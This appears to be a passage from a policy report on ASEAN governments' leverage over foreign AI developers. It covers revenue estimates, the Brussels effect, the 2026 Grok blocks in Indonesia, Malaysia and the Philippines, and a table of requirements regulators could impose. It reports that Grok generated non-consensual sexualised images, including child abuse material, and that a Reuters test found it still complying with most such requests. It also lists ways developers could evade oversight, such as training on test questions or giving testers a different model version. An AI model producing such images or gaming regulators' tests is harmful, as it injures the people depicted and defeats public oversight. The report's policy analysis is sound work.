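ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in September 2026, according to the software vendor Airefs. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* (2026) reported that India had reached 100 million by February, second only to the United States, so Indonesia must have had fewer then. Indonesia may also have since fallen out of the top five. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* lists the United States, India, Brazil, Japan and France among the largest markets, though its data come from an outside tracking firm, which may count differently from OpenAI.

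Few of these users pay. *e-Conomy SEA* puts personal subscriptions at 1–2%, but news reports differ on whether that is a share of the population or of AI users. *谷歌等报告：东南亚AI用户达2.43亿 企业变现不止于订阅* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, gives it as a share of the population. *东南亚AI商业逻辑* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, gives it as a share of AI users. The region has about 690 million people and 243 million AI users, so the first reading implies nearly three times as many subscribers.

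Prices also vary. OpenAI brought ChatGPT Go, a plan costing less than $5 a month, to Indonesia in September 2025 and to 16 more Asian countries the following month, as Gülen (2025) reported. Its standard Plus plan costs $20 a month in the United States. Multiplying out these figures gives a range for what all suppliers together earn from personal subscriptions in a year:

| If the payers are | Subscribers | Everyone pays $5 a month | Everyone pays $20 a month |
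|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2% of users | 2.4–4.9 million | $150–290 million | $580 million–$1.2 billion |
| 1–2% of the population | 7–14 million | $410–830 million | $1.7–3.3 billion |

The $5 column is probably closer to the truth for most of the region, and the $20 column for Singapore.

### Revenue and what it can buy

Even the top of that range is small compared with the companies' revenue. Airefs puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of September 2026, and Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates Anthropic's at $80 billion at the end of October. Personal subscriptions in Southeast Asia, across all suppliers, would equal between 0.1% and 2.5% of those two companies' combined revenue.

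Businesses bring in more revenue than subscribers, at least for Anthropic. Less than 20% of its 2025 revenue came from subscriptions and about a third came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's report on the company's stock market filing, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). These totals don't show how much came from Southeast Asia. The region produces between 3 and 4% of world output, so if it bought the same share of AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $4–5 billion a year there. This estimate is probably too high, because firms that pay low wages save less by automating work.

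The two companies' revenue from the whole region is therefore plausibly between a few hundred million dollars and about $5 billion a year. Governments could narrow this range with tax data. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand all charge consumption tax on digital services sold from abroad, so their tax offices should have better figures on paid sales than any published survey. Ministries should ask them for these figures before negotiating.

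Revenue is still not the same as R. Someone who uses a free chatbot brings in little money, and the supplier has to pay for the computing power they use. The Decoder reports that about 5% of ChatGPT's users pay and that almost 90% live outside the United States and Canada. It adds that foreign users are worth far less to advertisers, citing Pinterest, a social media company that earns $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere. Blocking a free service might save its owner money in the short run. Companies keep such services open because they hope to sell subscriptions and advertising later. A government that cites its tens of millions of users therefore has less bargaining power than it seems, and one with a few large banks and telecoms companies as paying customers may have more.

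Suppose one supplier earns a margin of $100 million a year in the region, which is well inside the range above. If it put the chance of exclusion at 50% and expected exclusion to remove 80% of that margin, the governments' leverage would be $40 million a year. That should easily cover tests in the main local languages, documentation and some staff to answer regulators, but not retraining a frontier model. If the supplier put the chance of exclusion at 5%, the leverage would fall to $4 million a year, and the supplier might consider even the tests optional.

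The chance of exclusion, q, therefore matters as much as the size of the market, and governments can change it faster. Several ASEAN members have no law that would let them exclude an AI system for failing to meet a condition, so a company can reasonably put q near zero there. The temporary blocks on the chatbot Grok in early 2026 probably raised that estimate somewhat.

### The Brussels effect

The European Union is the usual example of a market whose rules foreign companies obey. In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, used the term "Brussels effect" for what often happens next: companies apply EU rules worldwide, even where no law requires it, because one version of a product is cheaper than two. She gave five conditions:

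1. The market is large.
2. Its regulators have the expertise to write good rules and the power to punish breaches.
3. Its rules are stricter than other countries'.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
5. Companies cannot cheaply split their production by market.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied this reasoning to the EU's AI Act when it was still a proposal. In its analysis, a company first decides whether to stay in the European market, and then whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere too. Selling one version everywhere may lose the company some foreign customers and raises its running costs abroad. Keeping two versions means duplicating engineering work and complying separately with whatever other countries require. The duplication is most expensive when a rule affects an early stage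 of development, such as a model's initial training, because the company has to maintain two lines of development from that point on.

They concluded that EU rules would probably spread for some high-risk products, such as medical devices and some tools for managing workers, and for some general-purpose models. They thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. If they are right, a hospital in Da Nang that imports a diagnostic device can expect European law to give it some protection even if ASEAN does nothing, while the bank in Jakarta can expect little.

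### ASEAN against the five conditions

Market size is ASEAN's most obvious weakness. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, based on its share of AI spending (about 20%), the software market (22%) and world output (15%). Measured by output, ASEAN's share is 3 to 4%. Siegmann and Anderljung also argue that rules spread more easily when a few multinational companies dominate an industry. A few such companies do dominate frontier AI, but this helps every large regulator, and the EU most of all.

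ASEAN's regulatory capacity is uneven. Singapore has 3.5 AI professionals per 1,000 workers, Malaysia has 0.5, and Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam have roughly 0.2 each, according to the OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era*. Poorly drafted rules also weaken a government's bargaining position, because they raise C without making anyone safer. Vietnam did this on a small scale when it required notifications through a portal that did not yet exist.

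A strict Southeast Asian rule adds to companies' obligations only where it requires more than they already do to comply with EU rules. Most of the duties Vietnam imposes don't require more, and Vietnam dropped its draft rules on the most powerful models. Requiring tests in Thai, Khmer or Bahasa Indonesia would add an obligation, since no European regulator has a reason to ask for them.

The condition about things that cannot move is partly met. People in Manila will not move abroad to use a chatbot, and a licensed bank cannot take its customers abroad. But users can reach a blocked website through a foreign connection, and a firm can switch to a downloaded open-weight model. Demand also seems sensitive to price, since few people pay even $5, so a supplier that passed compliance costs on to subscribers could lose many of them.

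The fifth condition, on splitting production, works differently for ASEAN because its governments need companies to comply only in Southeast Asia, not to change AI products worldwide. Companies can meet some demands separately, such as a Vietnamese test report, at little cost and without having to do anything in Europe or America. Altering a model's training, however, would affect every customer in the world for the sake of 3 or 4% of the market. ASEAN should therefore prefer demands that companies can meet separately, even though these make a Brussels effect unlikely.

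### What companies have done in Europe since 2025

Companies have responded to European rules by extending some practices worldwide, building regional versions of some products and delaying others.

Compliance is clearest for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for these models in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The signatories' safety frameworks, which describe how they test for dangerous abilities, are public and cover models sold everywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic had such frameworks before the EU adopted the AI Act, though, so the EU is only partly responsible for them. EU law also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which ASEAN officials can read too. Developers send more detailed reports on each model to the EU's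 AI Office, but no ASEAN regulator receives them automatically.

Apple, by contrast, released its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024 but didn't bring them to European iPhones until the spring of 2025, a delay it blamed on the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Meta's AI assistant reached the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch, following a dispute over the use of Europeans' personal data for training. The EU version was text-only and had fewer functions. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models under terms that withheld them from developers based in the EU but allowed Europeans to use finished products built on them.

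These cases are imperfect tests of the AI Act. Apple's and Meta's delays arose from other laws, and the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so most of Siegmann and Anderljung's predictions about medical and hiring products remain untested. Still, the cases suggest what even a strong regulator should expect. None of these companies left Europe, but Europeans waited five to 18 months and sometimes received a more limited product. A region with about a quarter of the EU's output should expect longer waits if its rules are similarly demanding.

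ASEAN can make lighter demands, such as asking for a copy of a model report that a developer has already written for Brussels. Sending the copy to Jakarta costs almost nothing and the EU has already set the precedent, so C and S are both close to zero, though the company may worry about leaks as more governments hold the file. Even modest leverage could be enough for such a demand. Siegmann and Anderljung make a related point when they advise governments outside Europe to consider keeping their rules compatible with the EU's.

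Borrowing from Europe in this way has two limits. First, Siegmann and Anderljung expected less of an effect on Chinese companies, because those that sold abroad usually had separate products for foreign markets. That matters more in Southeast Asia, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are serious competitors, than in most of the West. Second, European documents cover European concerns. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, summarise criticism that rules copied from the EU suit developing countries badly because those countries have different social norms, economies and capacity to enforce rules. ASEAN should save its bargaining power for obtaining local evidence, such as tests on Indonesian loan files.

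### Growth as leverage

Companies also consider what a market will be worth later. Southeast Asia's digital economy should reach $368 billion in 2026, up 17% from 2025, according to *South-east Asia’s digital economy to hit US$368b in 2026* (Chee, 2026). The *e-Conomy SEA* report forecasts more than $1 trillion by 2035, which implies growth of about 12% a year. These figures measure spending on goods and services through digital platforms, so only a small part could ever reach AI developers. But the report also finds that generative AI spread four times as fast as mobile internet did in its first three years.

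A supplier shut out in 2027 would lose several years of growth as well as one year's margin, because its rivals would meanwhile sign up banks and train office workers. This raises the cost of exclusion well above L × R for the current year. The effect is strongest for a company hoping to catch up with its competitors in the region.

Much of the growth may come through businesses. Florian Hoppe, a partner at Bain, argues that companies can make money from AI in the region without charging consumers directly, 东方财富网 reported. Shopee, a large online marketplace, uses AI chatbots to handle about 80% of customer enquiries, and its cost per contact fell by 30% in a year. Growth through businesses should help regulators, who can reach Shopee more easily than the companies that supply its models.

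The same figures can make a government less willing to act. If a block on one supplier raised Shopee's costs, the company and its sellers would complain to ministers within days, whereas the benefits of a stricter test would be gradual and hard to see. The faster AI spreads, the more an exclusion would harm the country that orders it. A supplier that understands this will lower its estimate of q, so growth may raise one part of the government's leverage while reducing another. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, argues that because the United States and China dominate AI, Southeast Asian countries need open markets to obtain the technology. This is a reasonable argument against expensive conditions, but a much weaker one against requiring a document that the supplier has already written.

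### Data centres as leverage

The OECD reports that investment in AI data centres in ASEAN has exceeded $50 billion, with $25 billion in Malaysia, $9 billion in Singapore and $8 billion in Thailand. A finished data centre cannot be moved, and for decades it needs electricity, water and permits, which the host government can withhold. A foreign investor is therefore in its strongest position before it builds and loses power once it has invested, a pattern the economist Raymond Vernon called the "obsolescing bargain".

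However, governments should be careful about counting this as leverage over AI developers. A data centre's owner is often a cloud company or a property firm, and the developer may be only a tenant. The connection between owner and developer is closest where the cloud company also develops models, as Google does, or sells them for others. Amazon, Google and other distribution partners accounted for about 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025. Pressure on Google's data centre in Thailand could therefore affect more than one developer. It could also hurt local firms that rent computing power there but aren't involved in the dispute.

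Vernon's argument also suggests why such investment may weaken a government's resolve. Countries are still competing for the next data centre, and the investor still has all its early bargaining power over that one. A Malaysian minister may hesitate to enforce an AI rule, even with $25 billion already invested in the country, if the next $5 billion could go to Thailand. Even without a threat from the investor, the investment ministry will raise this concern, and it usually has more influence in cabinet than the office that supervises AI.

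A government can reduce this problem by publishing its access conditions before it negotiates land, power and tax breaks. Investors can then include the cost in their plans and cannot later call the conditions a breach of faith. Malaysia, which is still preparing its AI bill, could do this for any data centre it has not yet approved.

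## What happened when states blocked foreign digital services

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok, the xAI chatbot built into Elon Musk's social media platform, X. All three restored access within about three weeks, after X or xAI promised changes. The episode is the most direct evidence of how a frontier developer reacts when Southeast Asian governments block its product.

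### The Grok blocks, day by day

In late 2025, X users found that Grok would alter photographs of real people on request, and many used it to make women and children appear undressed. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Grok produced and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X.

Before Malaysia restricted Grok, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), which regulates telecoms and online content, sent the companies notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards. X replied on 7 and 9 January with measures that relied mainly on users reporting images after someone had made them. The commission found that this did not address risks in the tool's design, according to Wong (2026), in *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards*.

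Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January. Its communications ministry, Komdigi, had found in an initial check that there were no adequate rules to stop Grok from turning people's photos into pornography, according to VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*. The ministry also asked X for an explanation.

Malaysia followed on 11 January by ordering internet providers to restrict Grok's website and mobile app, but X itself stayed accessible. Two days later the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, called X's answers unsatisfactory and said he was considering legal action, Bernama (2026) reported.

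On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from making sexualised images in public posts, with further restrictions in places where such images are illegal. The Philippines announced its own block hours later, on 15 January. Renato Paraiso, head of the country's cybercrime centre, said of X's announcement, "We cannot make decisions based on announcements," according to AFP's *Philippines says plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes* (2026). The telecoms regulator received the formal request on 16 January and cut access within 24 hours. Officials had no recorded local case of abuse and described the step as a precaution, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026).

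The Philippines restored access on 21 January, five days after the formal request. Fahmi met X's representatives the same day, and Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January. Indonesia's minister was still waiting for assurances in the last week of January, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026). The ministry announced a conditional restoration on 31 January.

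The table lists the main terms. Most of them come from the regulators' statements in ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) and Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI* is the source for Indonesia's legal basis.

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
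|---|---|---|---|
| Law cited | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, on private online services | Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, on obscene and offensive content | Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 |
| Demand | An explanation, then compliance with Indonesian rules | Safeguards that prevent harmful images, especially of women and children | An end to sexual deepfakes, especially of minors |
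| Commitment | A letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for incidents | Confirmation that the required safeguards were in place | Removal of features that could create deepfakes, and of all pornography |
| Monitoring promised | Continuous checks, with a new block if the ministry finds violations | Continuous monitoring | Close monitoring by the cybercrime centre and the telecoms regulator |

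These commitments are vague. According to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026), the Malaysian commission did not say which measures X had taken. Indonesia's letter was more detailed, but the published summary lists kinds of measures without targets, such as the share of improper requests that Grok must refuse. The Philippine promise seems to have become narrower within days. Paraiso first said that Grok would no longer allow any content manipulation, but the communications department's later account, in Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026), mentions only tighter restrictions on prompts about real people and stricter moderation.

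### What the blocks caused

Grok changed in January, but the three governments can claim only part of the credit. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. California also began an investigation at about the time of X's announcement. The European Union, France and India were scrutinising Grok by then too, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). X made its main changes after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok but before the Philippines did, so the Philippine block cannot have caused them. Because so many governments acted in the same week, nobody outside the company can say how much any one of them influenced its decisions.

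The blocks more clearly got the company's attention. Before Malaysia's block, X had sent replies that the minister considered pro forma. Ten days after it, X's representatives met him. Indonesia kept Grok offline for more than two weeks after X had announced its worldwide changes, and X eventually wrote the letter, which it probably would not have done for a government that had only complained.

Gadget Pilipinas' *DICT Ready to Lift Grok AI Ban Following xAI Safety Pledges* quotes the Philippine communications secretary, Henry Aguda, as telling xAI, "If you protect the Philippines, we'll unblock that." He also offered to let the company use the country as a reference elsewhere. A company facing an international scandal may well value such an endorsement more than its revenue from the Philippines.

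Britain and the EU have moved much more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in mid-October, and the European Commission, which opened its case on 26 January, had not decided it by early December. *Grok* (Trajano, 2026), published by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, presents the contrast in the three Southeast Asian countries' favour, describing them as early movers that applied existing laws to a new harm. They did act faster, but a European investigation can end in a fine and a reasoned finding that X broke the law. The Southeast Asian governments lifted their blocks on the basis of promises, and Malaysia and the Philippines gave up their main means of pressure before they had much evidence about the repaired product.

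### Whether the promises held

The later evidence is discouraging, though none of it comes from Southeast Asia. A think tank that analysed Grok content in mid-January found that an overwhelming majority of it showed nudity or sexual activity (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*). That share includes images of invented people and consenting adults, so it does not measure abuse directly.

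Reuters ran a more useful test, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to put the subjects in sexualised or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not agreed. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. On 27 and 28 January, after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access, it complied with 29 of 43. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. The reporters also found that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer such images than before, so X had kept at least the most visible part of its promise.

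The reporters were in Britain and the United States, and they did not request full nudity. X may have applied stricter settings in Malaysia or the Philippines, so the test does not prove that it broke its promise to either country. But the test involved only nine people and fewer than a hundred prompts, and the Malaysian commission could have repeated it in Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon. The Philippine authorities reported that several agencies had carried out a technical assessment and said they were satisfied. But their announcement gave no results, and they relied on information from xAI to conclude that the immediate problem was over.

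In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. Old images may remain online after a company disables the tool that made them, so this is weaker evidence about the safeguards. But it suggests that xAI's practice fell short of a promise to exclude all pornography, like the one it made to the Philippines.

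### Four other disputes

Governments had used similar pressure on foreign technology companies before, with different demands.

| Case | Demand | Length | Main concession | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia's registration rule, 2022 | Register with the ministry | A few days for most large services | Registration | Services returned |
| Indonesia's iPhone 16 ban, 2024–25 | 40% local content | Over five months | More than $300 million of promised investment | Sales began in April 2025, without an iPhone factory |
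| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | Compliance with privacy law | Ten weeks | New privacy terms and an end to some data transfers | Downloads resumed |
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Privacy notices, user rights and age checks | Four weeks | Most of the demands | Service returned, with a fine in 2024 |

Indonesia's registration rule, which it later used against Grok, is Regulation 5 of 2020. It requires private online services, including foreign ones, to register, remove prohibited content within 24 hours (four hours in urgent cases) and give officials access to data for supervision and criminal investigations. Google, Meta and Netflix registered shortly before the deadline in July 2022. On 30 July the ministry blocked several companies that had not, including PayPal, Yahoo and the games shop Steam. Some Indonesians could no longer reach their money in PayPal, so the next day the ministry unblocked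 the service for five working days to let them withdraw it. Steam and Yahoo returned within days, and PayPal registered too. In November 2025 the ministry warned 25 more unregistered services, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, that it might block them.

The iPhone dispute was about industrial policy. In October 2024, Indonesia's industry ministry barred Apple from selling the iPhone 16 because the company had not met local content rules. Apple's reported offers rose from about $10 million to $100 million, and the government rejected both. The agreement of February 2025 included more than $300 million for component production, plus local research and training, but Apple did not agree to make iPhones in Indonesia. The government got many times the first offer by holding out, but it was blocking a physical product, which is much easier than blocking a website.

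South Korea's privacy commission announced in February 2025 that DeepSeek had suspended new downloads of its app. The company admitted it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open. The commission then found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a Chinese cloud company without consent. DeepSeek stopped those transfers and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

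DeepSeek behaved differently in Italy. When the Italian data protection authority questioned it in January 2025, the company said that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block two days after sending its questions. A foreign developer may therefore cooperate with one regulator and dismiss another within a few weeks.

Italy's earlier dispute with OpenAI began on 31 March 2023, when the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users. The service reopened on 28 April with clearer notices, age checks and a form for people who did not want OpenAI to train on their data. The authority had also wanted people to be able to correct false statements about themselves, but OpenAI said this was technically impossible for the time being and offered deletion instead. Restoring the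 service did not settle whether the original training was lawful, and in December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million over its handling of personal data. The company said it would appeal.

### Costs to users and ways round a block

The blocks affected users very differently. Most people who lost Grok could switch to ChatGPT or Gemini at once. Malaysian officials had recorded only 17 reports or complaints about Grok by 22 January, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026), so they had little public evidence of harm to weigh against even this small inconvenience. South Korea disrupted users even less by stopping only new downloads. Indonesia's block on PayPal was more disruptive because customers could not simply move their balances to another company, and the government backed down within a day. A ministry that plans to block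 an AI system should first find out which banks, hospitals and small firms depend on it, since their complaints will decide how long the block lasts.

The best measurements come from Italy. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work that more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries did on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ChatGPT restriction and then recovered. Searches for tools to bypass blocks rose at the same time, as did use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations. By midweek, the programmers had apparently found substitutes or ways to regain access to ChatGPT.

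Similar methods work in Southeast Asia. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user in Jakarta appear to be in another country, and many people in Indonesia already have one because the country has blocked pornography and gambling sites for years. Grok was also available inside X, and an internet provider can block a whole website much more easily than one feature within it. Trajano warns that separate national bans may push harmful content into less regulated places. No published figures show how many people evaded the Grok blocks.

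A block still puts pressure on a company when some people evade it, because the company loses the ordinary users who stay away. It is less effective at protecting victims, because the people most determined to make abusive images are also the most likely to install a VPN. The person altering a Manila victim's photograph may also be in Texas, where a Philippine order has no effect.

### Features, training and release

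Companies conceded most readily when a change took little money or effort and could be limited to one country. Registration is mainly paperwork. DeepSeek could redirect data and rewrite its terms without touching its model, and OpenAI could add an age check for Italians alone. Grok's image editing was an especially easy target, and X gave up little by complying. Anyone with a phone could see the fault, rival products already refused such requests, and X could restrict the feature in some countries and not others.

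The Malaysian commission's notices raised broader concerns about risks in Grok's design, but it lifted the restriction after X confirmed that users could no longer produce explicit images. X could meet that standard by filtering requests, without changing the underlying model's ability to make the images. Vergnolle refers to accusations that xAI trained the model on child abuse material. If they are true, part of the problem lies in the training data, which none of the three governments is known to have asked about.

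A demand about how a model is trained would be harder to win, because the change would affect customers everywhere. It would also be harder to check, because officials could not confirm the change by prompting the model. They would need records from the developer or an inspector with access to its computers. Italy came closest to such a demand when it asked OpenAI to correct false statements, which was the part OpenAI said it could not meet.

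Demands about release also face a timing problem. All these governments acted after the product was on sale, and a block in one country does not stop a developer from launching a model elsewhere. None of them asked a company to delay or cancel a model worldwide, so there is no example of such a demand succeeding or failing. The Grok case gives reason to think that governments can get a harmful feature removed from a consumer product. It does not prove that ASEAN could make xAI retrain a model or hold one back, which would be much harder.

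### The same powers and political speech

When a British ban on X seemed possible, Musk said the government wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). Free speech is a weak defence of digitally undressing strangers, since people have no right to sexual pictures of someone who never agreed to them. Trajano adds that the Southeast Asian governments justified their blocks on grounds of digital safety and the protection of rights, not religious morality.

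A stronger reason for worry is that Malaysian and Philippine authorities have used blocking orders and content laws against journalists and critics. In 2015 the MCMC blocked *Sarawak Report*, a news site that was investigating the theft of billions of dollars from the state fund 1MDB. In 2018 a Malaysian court convicted the artist Fahmi Reza under Section 233, the provision cited against Grok, for drawing the prime minister as a clown. In June 2022 the Philippine telecoms regulator ordered internet providers to block more than two dozen websites that the national security adviser had linked to communist rebels, including the news outlets *Bulatlat* and *Pinoy Weekly*. *Bulatlat* had to go to court to get its site unblocked. Indonesia's Regulation 5 prohibits content that "disturbs the public", which could include a good deal of journalism.

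The Philippine legal basis is also less secure than it looks. The Cybercrime Prevention Act originally let the justice department block data without a court order, but the Supreme Court struck down that power in 2014. Because xAI negotiated, no judge had to decide whether the communications department could still block a service without a court order by writing to the telecoms regulator. A company with a better reputation, or one defending political content, might have sued and won.

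Blocking a news site removes one publisher, but these powers carry an added danger when they apply to chatbots. A government can use the threat of a block to press a developer to change the answers that millions of people receive about an election or a corruption case. The public might never notice, because the service would stay online. The Grok commitments show how this could happen. X's letter to Indonesia promised to limit features and tighten internal policies, and the ministry released only a summary.

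Malaysia still has time to write narrower powers into its AI bill. The bill could allow blocking only for listed harms such as sexual images of children, require written reasons and prompt review by a judge, and make each order expire after perhaps 30 days unless a court renews it. It could also require the regulator to publish every commitment companies make in exchange for access, except details that would help people evade the safeguards. Smaller sanctions before a full block would also help, starting with suspending only the harmful feature. These rules would not have slowed any of the three governments much in acting against Grok, because the harm was obvious and a judge could have confirmed it in a day.

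## Deciding what to require of a foreign developer

The promises that ended the Grok blocks were vague. A regulator can get more from a foreign developer by deciding beforehand what to ask for. The table lists ten possible requirements, from the lightest, a phone number, to the heaviest, a veto over new models. The costs in the table are rough judgements, because developers rarely publish what they spend on meeting such requirements.

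| Requirement | What the developer hands over | Cost to the developer | What the regulator learns | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point | Names, phone numbers, an address for legal papers | Almost none | Whom to call | Name someone with no authority |
| Safety framework and model documentation published elsewhere | Copies, with a statement that they cover the local version | A few hours per model | How the company tests for severe dangers | Vague wording, heavy redaction |
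| Notice of model changes | Date and description of each significant change | Small, but may slow updates | When banks and hospitals should retest | Call a large change minor |
| Incident reports | An account of what went wrong | Staff time, embarrassment, legal exposure | Faults that outsiders cannot see | Define incidents narrowly, or look for them slowly |
| Test results in local languages | Scores, sample questions, method | Perhaps $100,000 or more | Whether the model works for local people | Choose easy questions, or train on the test |
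| Access for outside testers | Accounts, computing time, permission to probe | Moderate | Evidence the company did not select | Supply a different version |
| Advance notice of release | Launch date, summary of new abilities | Risk of leaks to rivals | How long it has to prepare | Call the launch a preview |
| Testing before release | Access to an unreleased model | Delay, risk to secrets | Dangers the public has not yet met | Change the model after the test |
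| Inspection of weights or training | The trained parameters, or records of how the company made them | Risk of losing its most valuable asset | How the model came to behave as it does | Show incomplete records |
| Power to stop a release | The final decision on launch | Possibly a whole product | Nothing in itself | Launch from another country |

### The lighter requirements

A contact point is useful only if the person who answers can act. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to name three contacts, so officials should still be able to reach someone if one of them resigns. Vietnam's rule for high-risk systems requires only one contact.

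The large American developers already publish their safety frameworks and, for each model, a document describing it and its test results, often called a system card. A regulator therefore gains little by demanding these documents alone. It would gain more from a signed statement that they cover the version sold in the country, with a list of any differences. Safeguards can differ by country, as Grok's did, and a Malaysian official could not tell from a system card written in California which settings applied in Kuala Lumpur.

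The hard part of requiring notice of changes is deciding which changes count. California and New York largely leave this to the developer, whose framework describes when it considers a model modified enough to need a new report. A Southeast Asian rule could use triggers that outsiders can check, such as a new version name, the withdrawal of an old version, or a fall of more than three points on a fixed local test. The hospital in Da Nang would then know when to retest its tool for sorting patients.

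Local-language results are the one item in the lighter half of the table that a developer may have to produce from scratch. California's transparency reports must list the languages a model supports, but a model can support Khmer and still perform poorly in it. If native speakers wrote and graded 2,000 questions in each of six languages at $10 a question, the full set would cost $120,000. That is small even compared with the lower of the two earlier estimates of regional leverage, $4 million a year. The regulator should keep some questions secret so that companies can't train their models on the answers.

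### The heavier requirements

Anyone can buy an account and question a commercial model, but outside testers need the developer's help to do more. They need usage limits high enough for thousands of prompts and a promise not to close their accounts when they try to provoke dangerous answers. Some tests also require a version with fewer safeguards, which a company will not give to testers it does not know.

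Developers are rarely required to give advance notice of a release. California and New York require a transparency report by the time a model launches, so a company can publish it on launch day. EU law can give more warning, because a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for the strictest duties, and it may learn this well before launch. For a central bank in Southeast Asia, two weeks' notice of a launch would matter most if the new model were much better at finding software flaws, because banks could patch their systems before its release.

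Governments that test AI models before release have mostly done so by agreement with the developer. Anthropic let American and British government institutes test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in 2024. Separate tests by all eleven ASEAN members would take too long for companies that release several models a year, so ASEAN could realistically ask for a single regional tester or for a role in the tests an existing institute runs.

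Anyone with a copy of a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model, so a developer will resist sending them to any government, and its home government may forbid it. Inspectors would also learn little from the weights themselves, which are billions or even trillions of numbers. They would learn more from training records, such as what data the company used and which faults it noticed but did not fix. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Few ASEAN regulators have the staff for such evaluations, and trade commitments may restrict demands for source code.

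Any state with a suitable law can block the release of a model on its own territory, but no state other than the developer's home state can reliably block it everywhere. The European Commission can restrict or recall a general-purpose model only within the EU market. New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid a fee. A company can meet these conditions without showing that the model is safe.

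### Asking for what already exists

A regulator can start by listing the documents that other governments already require a foreign developer to produce, since sending copies takes the developer little work. An authority with real power over the company will also be reading those documents. California, for example, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The ban is not limited to statements made to Californian officials, so a false safety claim in a file sent to officials in Jakarta might also breach it.

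Five sets of rules matter most here. The American thresholds in the table are numbers of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Illinois deadlines come from Illinois Senate Republicans (2026), the Illinois fines from the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), and California's maximum fine from another law firm, Steptoe.

| Rules | Models covered | Main documents | Incident deadline | Outside checks | Largest fine |
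|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose models, usually above 10²³ operations; strictest duties above 10²⁵ | Technical file, information for businesses, training data summary; for the strictest tier, a safety framework and a report on each model | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators in most cases under the code; AI Office may evaluate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
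| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶; fullest duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety framework, transparency report, quarterly summary of risks from internal use | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None required, but the company must disclose any it used | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
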